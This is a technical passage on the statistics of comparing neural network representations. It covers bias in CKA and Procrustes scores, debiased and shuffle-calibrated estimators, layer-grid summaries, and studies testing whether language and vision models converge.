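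The same paper proposes an estimator with less bias. The sum of the singular values of the covariance between the two models is hard to estimate, but the sums of their even powers have unbiased estimators that never use the same prompt twice in one product. Each singular value is the square root of its square, so the method approximates the square root with a polynomial and estimates the sum of the singular values from the sums of even powers. A polynomial with more terms fits the square root better, which lowers the bias, but high powers are hard to estimate, so the variance rises. The researcher sets a limit on the bias, and the method chooses the polynomial's coefficients to minimize the worst-case error.

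In simulations, the new estimator's 95% confidence intervals missed the true value 2.3% of the time. For recordings from mouse visual cortex, with 40 neurons in each group and 400 images, the intervals covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. With about 2,800 images, they narrowed to roughly 0.25 to 0.75. When the true similarity was 1, the new estimator was more biased than the ordinary one.

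The method seems most valuable when data are expensive, as in neuroscience. Someone comparing language models can usually run more prompts instead. The paper also reports that, for two image networks, the upward bias of the ordinary score depended on the effective dimension. Giving every model the same small set of prompts therefore doesn't make a comparison of many models fair, because the models with the highest effective dimensions will tend to look the most similar.

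### Debiased CKA

Since the inflation of CKA comes from comparing each prompt with itself, the natural remedy is to leave those comparisons out. Chun and colleagues give the estimator that Song and colleagues derived for this purpose, which Nguyen and colleagues used in minibatch CKA. We start from the Gram matrices without centering them and set their diagonals to zero, which gives K̃ and L̃. Three sums follow:

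- S₁ is the sum of the products of matching entries of K̃ and L̃.
- S₂ is the sum of all entries of K̃ times the sum of all entries of L̃.
- S₃ is the sum, over prompts, of the prompt's row total in K̃ times its row total in L̃.

The unbiased estimate of HSIC is

HSIC = [ S₁ + S₂ / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S₃ / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The terms with S₂ and S₃ perform the centering. Centering spreads part of each diagonal entry across its row and column, so deleting the diagonal after centering would not fully remove its effect. Debiased CKA uses this estimate for all three HSIC terms in the usual ratio.

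The formula also explains why X and Z have a debiased CKA score of 1.00. Between the two models, S₁ is 16, the S₂ term is 16.7 and the S₃ term is 16, so the bracket is 16.7. For each model compared with itself, the values are 34, 16.7 and 34, so the bracket is again 16.7. The terms that contain the difference between the models cancel with four prompts, but generally not with more.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares a table of random numbers with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to other random tables with 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed at zero across this range. By the baseline formula, ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71, and it would approach 1 only if both tables had far more columns than rows.

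They then compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high even after they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. For functional MRI, the matched score was only slightly above the shuffled one, and for magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, the two scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data. It was slightly positive for matched MRI data and showed no similarity for magnetoencephalography. Without the shuffled control, one could have concluded that both kinds of recording resembled the networks.

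Debiased CKA makes small prompt sets much more useful. For unrelated Gaussian clouds, its random variation around zero is about 1.4/n, whatever the width, or about 0.003 with 500 prompts. The score may vary more on real hidden states, particularly if a few prompts have extreme values. It can also be slightly negative, because the estimated HSIC between two unrelated models can fall below zero by chance.

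The ratio still has some bias, and *Centered Kernel Distance* proves that no estimator can remove it entirely. The proof uses two models. In the first, every dimension responds to the inputs in the same way. In the second, each dimension responds in that way with probability p and in an unrelated way otherwise. The true CKA between them is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1). The expected value of any estimator computed from a fixed number of dimensions is a polynomial in p, but the true CKA is not, so the two can't be equal over a whole range of p. The proof samples dimensions, but a similar argument should work for sampled prompts. The remaining bias shrinks as n grows, and Chun and colleagues found it was small in their tests.

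### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Debiasing requires a formula for each measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a calibration that works for any similarity measure, including Procrustes similarity. With the settings they use in their experiments, it has four steps:

1. Compute the score s for the matched tables.
2. Reorder the rows of Y at random and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
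3. Sort all 201 scores from lowest to highest and take the 191st as the threshold τ.
4. Compute the calibrated score, max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

The threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where K is the number of reorderings and α is the accepted rate of false positives. α was set to 0.05.

If the models are unrelated and the prompts are independent, the matched score s is equally likely to land at any of the 201 positions. Only ten positions lie above the threshold, so the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 10/201 of the time, or just under 5%. The p-value from the same list is (1 + k)/201, where k is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, so with 200 reorderings it can't be lower than about 0.005.

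The models of width 4,096 with a true CKA of 0.3 had an ordinary score of 0.924 on 500 prompts. The threshold would be about 0.892, which gives a calibrated score of (0.924 − 0.892)/(1 − 0.892), or 0.30. Calibration recovers the true value in this case because the ordinary score is a weighted average of that value and 1.

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on unrelated random tables with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns, drawn from normal and heavier-tailed distributions. The ordinary scores rose with the ratio of columns to rows (d/n), while the calibrated ones stayed at zero. False positives remained at or below 5% in every configuration. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate increased rapidly with the signal's strength, so controlling false positives reduced sensitivity only slightly. For CKA, the calibrated scores closely matched the debiased ones.

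The calibration corrects the zero point, but scores above zero can still be wrong. Suppose matching coordinates in two isotropic clouds have a correlation of 0.7. Their true Procrustes similarity is 0.70, but when n is much smaller than d, the calibrated score is about 0.49. It rises to 0.70 as prompts are added, so calibrated Procrustes scores from prompt sets of different sizes are not comparable. *Centered Kernel Distance* makes the same general objection, that an empirical zero point leaves the bias of the underlying estimate in place.

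The threshold also depends on α, so a paper that reports a calibrated score should state α. The guarantee assumes that every reordering is equally likely when the models are unrelated, and this assumption fails when the rows are tokens from the same prompts. Shuffling also works for the highest score among many layer pairs, but it requires a different threshold.

### Correcting for missing hidden dimensions

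Neuroscientists can record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain region. Chun and colleagues show that this makes debiased CKA too low. If the recordings contain Q_a and Q_b neurons from populations with effective dimensions γ_a and γ_b, and every neuron has the same variance, then the expected score is approximately

true CKA / √( (1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a) · (1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b) )

With 200 neurons sampled from each of two perfectly matching populations of effective dimension 300, the score is about 0.40 instead of 1. Adding stimuli does not correct this, because the error comes from sampling too few neurons.

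The cause is similar to that of the finite-prompt bias. The denominator of CKA compares each population with itself, so some products contain the same neuron twice, which makes the denominator too large. Chun and colleagues remove these products and rescale the rest. They tested the correction by splitting the electrodes in one region of a monkey's visual cortex into two groups, whose true CKA should be 1 on average. The corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the ordinary and debiased scores were well below it.

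They also dispute part of what Murphy and colleagues concluded. Debiased CKA gives zero for random tables of any width, but only because it corrects for the limited number of stimuli. When the true similarity is above zero, the score still depends on how many neurons the recording includes.

We normally record every hidden dimension of a language model, so the correction isn't needed. Chun and colleagues treat a network layer as having fully observed features. We are then measuring how similar these 4,096-dimensional hidden states are, and there is no larger population of dimensions to estimate.

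Applying the correction anyway would make the score no longer invariant to rotation, because the products it removes depend on the coordinate system. For example, model B and its rotated copy B′ compute the same function. If all their coordinates have the same variance and the effective dimension is 400, their corrected CKA would be about 1.1, although identical arrangements should score exactly 1. The correction makes sense for hidden states only if a researcher has kept a random subset of the coordinates, for example to save storage, and wants to estimate the score for the full layer.

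*Centered Kernel Distance* derives the same baseline, d/(n + d), for two isotropic Gaussian clouds of n points in d dimensions, but treats it as an underestimate of 1 because it regards the d dimensions as a sample from an infinite population. As the number of independent dimensions grows, every prompt becomes equally far from every other in both models, so the two arrangements become identical and the score approaches 1. A language model has a fixed width, so the relevant limit is more prompts rather than more dimensions, and the true value is 0.

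### Centered kernel distance

Another way to avoid the bias of CKA's ratio is not to take a ratio. The centered kernel distance (CKD) measures how far apart two centered Gram matrices are:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

Each Gram matrix here is divided by the width of its model. The formula for CKD² only adds and subtracts HSIC terms, so an unbiased estimate of each term gives an unbiased estimate of CKD². For language models with every dimension recorded, Song's estimator is enough for all three terms. For brain recordings, the terms that compare a population with itself also need the correction for sampled neurons.

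*Centered Kernel Distance* proves a bound on how much the estimate can vary. Let ε = 1/n + 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of sampled dimensions. Then

variance ≤ C · (CKD² · ε + ε²)

where C is a constant that depends on how extreme the activations can be. When the two systems differ clearly, the term with CKD² dominates, and the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, shrinks in proportion to √ε. When they are nearly identical, it shrinks in proportion to ε, which is faster. The complexity of the inputs does not enter the rate, so varied text does not in itself require vastly more prompts than simple text.

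The bound is less useful for choosing an exact number of prompts. The paper doesn't minimize the constant C, and for large activations C grows with their eighth power, so a few unusually large coordinates could make it very large. The paper instead recommends estimating the variance by resampling the data, except when the distance is close to zero, where ordinary resampling is unreliable. In its simulations, the variance of CKA followed no such regular pattern.

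CKD avoids the ratio but depends on scale. For X and Z, the three inner products give 68 + 68 − 2 × 32 = 72, before we divide by constants. If we double every number in X, we get 1,088 + 68 − 2 × 128 = 900, although the arrangement of the prompts hasn't changed. Hidden states in different language models can differ greatly in size, so CKD would often mainly measure that difference. Rescaling both models' hidden states to the same overall size first would solve this, but it brings back a ratio and some of its bias. CKD is therefore a better choice when the scale is meaningful, as it may be for two checkpoints from one training run. The paper does not claim that CKD is better than CKA in general.

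### Choosing n by plotting the score

The number of prompts a given pair of models needs depends on their effective dimensions and on how similar they are, so we can't calculate it in advance from these formulas. We can find it by computing the score on larger and larger random subsets of the prompts. The table shows what to expect from two Gaussian clouds with an effective dimension of 200 and a true CKA of 0.40.

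| Prompts | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

With real models, the debiased scores will scatter around their average, so it helps to draw ten or more subsets of each size and plot both the average and the spread. Each subset must contain the same prompts for both models, and those prompts should come at random from the whole collection. If we started with recipes and added computer programs later, the curve would reflect the change of topic as well as the change in n.

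The drop in score when the number of prompts, n, last doubled gives an estimate of the remaining error. The bias of ordinary CKA is roughly proportional to 1/n, so doubling n halves it, and the remaining error is about equal to the last drop. From 4,000 to 8,000 prompts, the score in the table falls by 0.014, and it is still about 0.015 too high. For Procrustes similarity between weakly related models, the bias is proportional to 1/√n, so the remaining error is about 2.4 times the last drop. A Procrustes curve can therefore look almost flat while still well above its final value. Plotting the held-out score next to it helps, since the two should approach the true value from opposite sides.

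We should draw each subset without replacement. Otherwise, some prompts would appear twice, and comparing the two copies would restore the self-similarity that debiased CKA is meant to remove. The spread of scores across the largest subsets understates the uncertainty, because those subsets share many of their prompts. Two random subsets of 4,000 from a collection of 8,000 have about half their prompts in common, so the spread at 1,000 or 2,000 is a better guide.

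When comparing several pairs of models, we need enough prompts for every pair's curve to flatten. The pair that needs the most prompts may not be the widest one. If we don't have enough prompts, debiased CKA is the safest of these scores to report, together with the number of prompts, n, and the shuffled baseline.

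## How layer choice changes the score

Each layer of a language model has its own hidden states, so the similarity score for two models depends on which layers are compared, even when there are enough prompts. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 possible layer pairs, each with its own score. A single reported score is either the score for one pair or a combination of several.

### Reading a grid of layer scores

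Running each model once over the prompts gives the hidden states of every layer, so researchers often compute all 288 scores and arrange them in a grid. The cell in row i and column j holds the score of layer i of model A against layer j of model B. If both models go through similar stages in the same order, the high scores form a ridge from the cell for both models' first layers to the cell for both models' last layers.

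When two models differ in depth, the ridge shows which layers correspond. Suppose model A has 12 layers and model B has 24. If each stage of processing takes up the same share of both models, layer 6 of model A scores highest against layer 12 of model B. If layer 4 of model A scores highest against that layer instead, model B takes half its layers to reach an arrangement that model A reaches after a third. The ridge can also be so broad that a block of layers has nearly the same score. The exact position of the highest score then means little, because another sample of prompts could move it by several layers.

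We can also compare each layer of a model with every other layer of the same model. The resulting grid has ones on the diagonal, and the other entries show how quickly the arrangement of prompts changes with depth. Kornblith and colleagues computed such grids for image networks of increasing depth. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but increasing it further reduced accuracy. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one, and classifiers trained on these layers showed that they added little.

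*Logic Before Language* (2026) trained language models from several random seeds and compared their self-comparison grids. For every kind of model tested, the correlation between the grids of two seeds was above 0.99. This doesn't show that the seeds have similar hidden states. Two models can have identical grids because their hidden states change at the same rate from layer to layer, even if they arrange the prompts in unrelated ways.

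### Why neighboring layers look alike

Neighboring layers of a transformer resemble each other because each layer adds an update to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place. For example, suppose the embeddings have variance 1 in every direction, and each layer adds an independent update with variance 0.09 in every direction. With many prompts, the CKA between layers i and j, where i is the earlier one, is

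(1 + 0.09i) / (1 + 0.09j)

The embedding layer (i = 0) has a CKA of 0.92 with layer 1, 0.69 with layer 5 and 0.48 with layer 12. Layers 11 and 12 have a CKA of 0.96, higher than layers 0 and 1, because the residual stream has grown and each update is a smaller part of it. In a real model, updates depend on the stream, so the scores will differ from these, but adjacent layers are similar for the same reason.

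In image networks with residual connections, Kornblith and colleagues found that activations in the residual stream, taken right after an addition, resembled one another, while activations from inside the blocks did not. Someone who compares the output of an attention block in one model with the residual stream of another may therefore get a low score because of the choice of layers rather than a difference between the models.

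CKA can be high even between distant layers of the same model. When Potter and colleagues compared the layers of the language model phi-4 with one another on 1,000 encyclopedia passages, the average CKA over all pairs was 0.92. The small number of prompts may have inflated this average.

### The embedding and final layers

Before the first layer, a hidden state depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. Averaging these states over a prompt therefore gives little more than a summary of which words the prompt contains. Two models given the same text can have similar representations at this point without having learned anything similar about sentences. With last-token pooling, CKA is undefined here if all prompts end with the same token.

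The model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to produce a score for each possible next token. The final layer therefore tends to arrange prompts by how they are likely to continue, which may separate prompts on the same subject. Some software also applies the model's final normalization to the last hidden state it returns but not to the others, so a sudden change at the last layer can come from the software. Researchers should at least treat both models the same way.

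### Four summaries of a grid

Most studies reduce the grid to one number, usually in one of these ways:

- **Same relative depth** pairs each layer with the layer at the same fraction of the other model's depth and averages those scores, or reports one of them. Layer 4 of 16 goes with layer 7 of 28. Layer 5 would go with layer 8.75, so we have to round.
- **The grid mean** averages all the scores.
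- **The mean of best matches** takes the highest score in each row and averages these, does the same for the columns, and averages the two results.
- **The single maximum** is the highest score in the grid.

The following made-up grids show two pairs of three-layer models. Rows are layers of the first model in each pair, and columns are layers of the second.

| | P: layer 1 | P: layer 2 | P: layer 3 | Q: layer 1 | Q: layer 2 | Q: layer 3 |
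|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Layer 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

| Summary | Pair P | Pair Q | More similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relative depth | 0.80 | 0.60 | P |
| Grid mean | 0.42 | 0.61 | Q |
| Mean of best matches | 0.80 | 0.70 | P |
| Single maximum | 0.80 | 0.90 | Q |

In pair P, each layer closely matches its counterpart in the other model but has little similarity to the other layers. In pair Q, all layers are moderately similar, and one combination stands out. Either pair could reasonably be called more similar, so a paper has to specify how it summarizes the layer scores.

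Under the grid mean, a model can score below 1 against itself, as phi-4 does. The grid mean also gives higher scores to models whose layers change little, because when one pair of layers matches well, many other pairs do too. The mean of best matches gives every model a score of 1 against itself, but it ignores layer order, so it would still be high if the early layers of one model matched the late layers of the other.

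Potter and colleagues computed both the grid mean and the mean of best matches for 23 language models, which makes 276 pairs if we count each model with itself. The least similar pair under both summaries was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with a grid mean of 0.106 and a mean of best matches of 0.288. They mainly wanted to relate similarity to how pairs of models behave when they interact, and the relation was consistent under both summaries. It was strongest for the early layers, which a mean over the whole grid would not show.

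### Why the maximum is inflated

Researchers often report only the highest score across all pairs of layers because they don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond. But the highest of many scores is high partly by chance. If the models are unrelated, each pair's score varies randomly around its baseline, so the highest score tends to rise with more pairs.

Gröger and colleagues prove a limit on this growth. Let M be the number of layer pairs, and suppose the scores of unrelated models all have the same mean μ and exceed it by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ measures their random variation. The probability that at least one of M scores exceeds μ by t is at most M times as large. This bound falls below 1 once t exceeds σ√(2 ln M), so a maximum much higher than that is unlikely. Adding up the probabilities over all t gives

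expected maximum ≤ μ + 3σ√(ln M)

for any M of at least 2. The scores don't have to be independent. The constant 3 is generous, and an earlier step in the proof gives the tighter bound in the last column of the next table. The third column shows the average maximum for independent, normally distributed scores.

| Layers in each model | Layer pairs | Average maximum above μ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
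| 12 | 144 | 2.6σ | 3.5σ |
| 32 | 1,024 | 3.2σ | 4.0σ |
| 80 | 6,400 | 3.7σ | 4.4σ |

Most of the inflation is already present with 12 layers, and going to 80 adds only about one σ. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so a real grid also behaves as if it had fewer independent scores.

The size of this error depends on σ. For debiased CKA on unrelated Gaussian clouds, σ is about 1.4/n with n prompts, so for two 32-layer models the maximum is too high by about 0.01 with 500 prompts and about 0.09 with 50.

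Ordinary CKA has a second problem, which can be much larger. The bound assumes that all layer pairs have the same baseline, but the baseline (the average shuffled score) depends on the effective dimensions of the two layers. With 1,000 prompts, it is 0.02 if both layers have an effective dimension of 20 and 0.20 if both have 200. Taking the maximum over the grid tends to favor layers with a high baseline, and a deeper model has more layers to choose from.

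### One shuffle for all layers

Calibrating each score separately and then taking the maximum does not solve the problem. Each of the 144 scores for two 12-layer models has a 5% chance of exceeding its own threshold when the models are unrelated. If the scores were independent, at least one would do so more than 99.9% of the time. Gröger and colleagues instead calibrate the maximum itself:

1. Compute the whole grid for the matched prompts and take its maximum, T.
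2. Reorder the prompts of model B at random, using the same new order for all its layers. Compute the whole grid again and take its maximum.
3. Repeat the second step 200 times, then calibrate T against the shuffled maxima in the same way as a single score.

We use the same shuffled prompt order for every layer to keep each prompt's hidden states matched across layers. If we shuffled each layer separately, the scores in a shuffled grid would be more independent of one another than those in the real grid. Their maximum would tend to be higher, making the threshold too strict.

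The same procedure works for the mean of best matches, which also involves selection, and for any other summary. Westfall and Young described the idea in 1993 for testing many hypotheses at once, before it was used on neural networks. The procedure requires 201 grids, but shuffling doesn't change the denominator of CKA, so only the numerators have to be recomputed.

To test the correction, Gröger and colleagues generated pairs of artificial models whose layers were independent random tables, with eight times as many columns as rows. The uncalibrated maximum score was higher with 128 layers than with 2, even though the models were unrelated, but the calibrated maximum stayed the same. The maximum was still inflated when they calibrated each score separately.

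### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. Part of their evidence was that more capable language models have hidden states more similar to those of vision models. They took the maximum similarity over layers. More capable language models also tend to be wider and deeper, which could raise that maximum if the scores aren't corrected for width and depth.

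Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and the images to vision models from five, which made 204 language-vision pairs. For each pair, they took the maximum score over layers and calibrated it with the shared shuffle.

Besides CKA and Procrustes, the study measured nearest-neighbor overlap. For each caption, this measure finds the ten other captions whose hidden states are closest in the language model, does the same for the matching image in the vision model, and counts how many of the ten neighbors agree. With k neighbors and n inputs, two unrelated models share a fraction k/(n − 1) of their neighbors on average, which is about 1% here. This baseline does not depend on the width of the models.

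The next table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' performance.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends mainly on the distances between close neighbors, also showed no alignment after calibration. The models therefore seem to place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. A comparison of the same language models with video models gave a similar result.

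The correlations describe a trend, and a weaker trend does not mean that the models are unrelated. A value of 0.45 is still well above zero. The 204 pairs are drawn from far fewer language models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 204 independent pairs. Gröger and colleagues say they found little evidence for global convergence, and do not claim to have refuted it.

### Calibrated maximum or fixed layers

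In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) replied that the calibration can itself remove the trend. They argue that the threshold for the maximum is close to the largest baseline in the grid, even if the highest matched score comes from a different pair of layers. The following made-up numbers show the effect, ignoring random variation.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
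|---|---|---|
| Highest matched CKA | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Baseline for that pair of layers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Largest baseline in the grid | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Calibrated score for that pair of layers | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The larger model is more similar to the vision model both before calibration and, at a fixed pair of layers, after it. But its maximum calibrated score is lower because another layer has a high effective dimension.

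Shi and colleagues tested this with four families of language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. The trend in the next table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its maximum CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
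| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the largest baseline grew at least as fast as the score, and the trend weakened greatly or reversed after calibration. In Pythia, the score grew by 0.024 each time the parameter count doubled, while the threshold grew by only 0.006, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. Calibration hardly changed the trends in debiased CKA, whose baseline is zero for every pair of layers.

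The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results at fixed layers also depend on how the hidden states are prepared. The procedure of Huh and colleagues clips extreme values and then scales each hidden state to length one. With this procedure, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbor overlap. Without the clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92.

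The reply seems correct that the re-test does not determine whether the overall arrangements converge. The calibrated maximum is still a valid test of whether any pair of layers is more similar than expected by chance, but it is poorly suited to comparing models of different sizes. Debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance is better for that comparison.

### Neighbor overlap on larger evaluation sets

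Nearest-neighbor overlap survived calibration, but it can depend on the size of the dataset. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues (2026) tested it on much larger sets of images and captions in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They found that the overlap between vision and language models collapsed unless the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the set, and concluded that the two kinds of model share only coarse structure.

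With more inputs, the ten nearest neighbors of each one lie closer to it, so the overlap depends on finer distinctions. Among 256 images of everyday scenes, the ten nearest to a picture of a dog might include other animals, while among 16,384 they might all be dogs. Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 at the smaller size to 0.0085 at the larger, which they attribute at least partly to this change of scale. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. A low overlap on a large set can therefore still be strong evidence that the models are related, even though most of their close neighbors differ.

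### What carries over to pairs of language models

Taking the maximum over layers inflates the score for statistical reasons, so it affects comparisons between two language models as much as comparisons between a language model and a vision model. The loss of the trend may not carry over to pairs of language models. Two language models can process exactly the same text, while an image and its caption contain different information, so the language models have more shared information to represent.

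Neighbor overlap is also more stable between closely related language models. Shi and colleagues included four pairs of 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. The median overlap for these pairs hardly changed as the evaluation set grew from 256 to 16,384 inputs, which suggests that the models represent both fine and coarse distinctions similarly. The same may not hold for models from different developers.

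Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence of convergence that does not depend on taking a maximum over layers, because they compared their monolingual Goldfish models at the last layer only. The average CKA between languages rose at each step as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while the shuffled baseline stayed low. The models are small and trained on little data by current standards, so the result is only weak evidence about whether large language models continue to converge.

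### Layer profiles between language models

A layer profile shows the scores for pairs of corresponding layers in order of depth. Zhou and colleagues found a nearly flat CKA profile between Goldfish models of different languages. The accuracy of the Procrustes rotation varied with depth, peaking at layers 6 to 8 of 12 when they searched for a sentence's translation among all sentences.

| English paired with | Best layer | Translations found |
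|---|---|---|
| French | 8 | 98.1% |
| Russian | 6 | 98.7% |
| Chinese | 8 | 97.7% |
| Arabic | 8 | 92.2% |

At the last layer, the average over all language pairs was only 77.5%. CKA can therefore stay flat across layers even when a rotation works much better at some layers than at others. This may be because CKA depends mostly on a few strong directions, while telling thousands of sentences apart requires many weaker ones.

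Zhou and colleagues found a different profile when they compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, another developer's English model that has the same width and number of layers. CKA was high at the embedding and final layers and lower in between. The Chinese Goldfish model and a Chinese version of Pythia showed the same pattern. In both comparisons, the matched score was higher than the shuffled score at every layer.

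Zhou and colleagues suggest that models from different developers converge on similar representations near the input and output but can process text differently in between. This is possible, but high agreement at the embedding layer is expected anyway when both models average word vectors over the same sentence. The lower CKA in the middle layers could also come from one or two very strong directions in just one model, which would reduce the score even if everything else matched. Computing debiased CKA with those directions removed would help distinguish this effect from a broader difference in processing.

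Shuffled baselines can also vary with depth and language. At the middle layer, the baseline was 0.41 for English paired with Amharic but about 0.25 for English paired with Tagalog, Swahili or Uzbek, although the matched scores were all between 0.80 and 0.84. A profile should therefore show the baseline at every layer.

For models of different depths, a profile requires a rule for pairing the layers. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by comparing only the last layers of five models, each from a different language and with between 16 and 28 layers. The average CKA was 0.71, against 0.18 after shuffling. The Goldfish results show, however, that a rotation may not work best at the last layer. Usama and Chang found an even stronger dependence on depth, with an average CKA of 0.875 in the layers before a model's decision and 0.274 after it.

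### Seed baselines

A seed baseline shows what score to expect from two models that differ only by chance. To measure it, we train the same architecture twice on the same data with different random seeds and compare the two runs layer by layer. If two runs of model A have a CKA of 0.80 at some layer, a score of 0.75 between models A and B at that layer means that B differs from A only slightly more than a second run of A would. If the two runs score 0.98, a score of 0.75 between A and B indicates a substantial difference.

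Studies differ in what the seed controls. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) compared two runs with identical data order, which differed only in dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) and in which words the model had to fill in. This isolates the noise within one training procedure, but two runs with different starting weights would probably differ more. *Unraveling Syntax* trained 30 seeds under each condition and compared all 435 pairs. This gives a good picture of the spread, although the scores are not independent because they come from only 30 runs.

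A seed baseline from one kind of training may not apply to another. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained models on one, two or three of seven tasks. Models trained on more tasks were more similar across seeds. They were also more similar to models trained on entirely different tasks, and most of this increase came from adding the second task. To compare a narrowly trained model with a broadly trained one, we would ideally measure a seed baseline for each. For large language models this is rarely possible, because developers usually release only one run.

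*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) used small models, which take little compute to train repeatedly. It compared two-layer transformers with LSTMs and GRUs, two kinds of recurrent network that read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The models learned five artificial tasks, including modular arithmetic and retrieving stored items. For each pair of architectures, the study averaged the layer grids over eight seeds and compared them with seed baselines for each architecture.

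The two recurrent networks were consistently more similar to each other than to the transformer. The difference was clearest on a task with nested brackets of two types, where a normalized index of convergence was 0.90 between the recurrent networks and 0.55 to 0.68 between them and the transformer. The transformer performed much worse than the recurrent networks under the training procedure used, so the lower index may partly reflect its failure to learn the task. CKA between architectures remained moderate even when all the models performed close to chance. The study suggests that this similarity comes from shared shortcuts or the structure of the data.

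## What a high or low score reflects

With enough prompts and a pair of layers fixed in advance, the score no longer reflects sampling noise or selection. It still depends on both how much the models have in common and how much variance the common part carries. A single high-variance direction that the models share can produce a high CKA by itself, and two models that compute the same function can have a low one.

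### One strong direction among 101

In the earlier example, two models share one direction of variance 100, and each has 100 further directions of variance 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. CKA squares the variances, which gives 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. Procrustes similarity is 100/200, or 0.50. The table adds two cases in which the models agree on everything except the strong direction.

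| What the models share | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The strong direction only | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| The 100 weak directions only | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| The 100 weak directions, and only one model has a strong direction | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Procrustes similarity is the same in the first two rows because the strong direction has as much variance as the 100 weak ones combined. CKA, however, drops from almost 1 to almost 0. Two representations can therefore have a CKA of 0.99 while differing in 100 weak directions, or a CKA of 0.01 while matching in all 100. The strong direction may represent something as simple as the topic of the prompt.

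*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) confirms this difference in weighting by altering one principal component at a time. If one weak direction changed in one of two identical models of the kind above, CKA would fall by 0.0001 and Procrustes similarity by 0.005. Converting Procrustes similarity to an angle makes such small differences easier to see, because the arccosine is steep near 1. A similarity of 0.995 corresponds to an angle of almost 6 degrees.

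### Very large activations in language models

Trained language models often have a few directions this strong. Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small number of activations in left-to-right language models are disproportionately large and occur at fixed positions, including the first token. Xiao and colleagues found the same year that attention heads put unusually high weight on the first tokens, largely regardless of what they are.

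In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared four open models on 24 pairs of related concepts. When he averaged a left-to-right model's hidden states over all tokens, almost any two words, including random pairs, had a cosine of about 1.000 because one early token dominated every average. He therefore left out the first token.

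The scores still looked wrong after that. He also computed them for untrained copies, with random weights, of one pair of models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base. The table covers the middle layers.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Training made the models far less alike, as measured by CKA and Procrustes. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few activation dimensions whose very large values dominate both measures more in trained models than in untrained ones.

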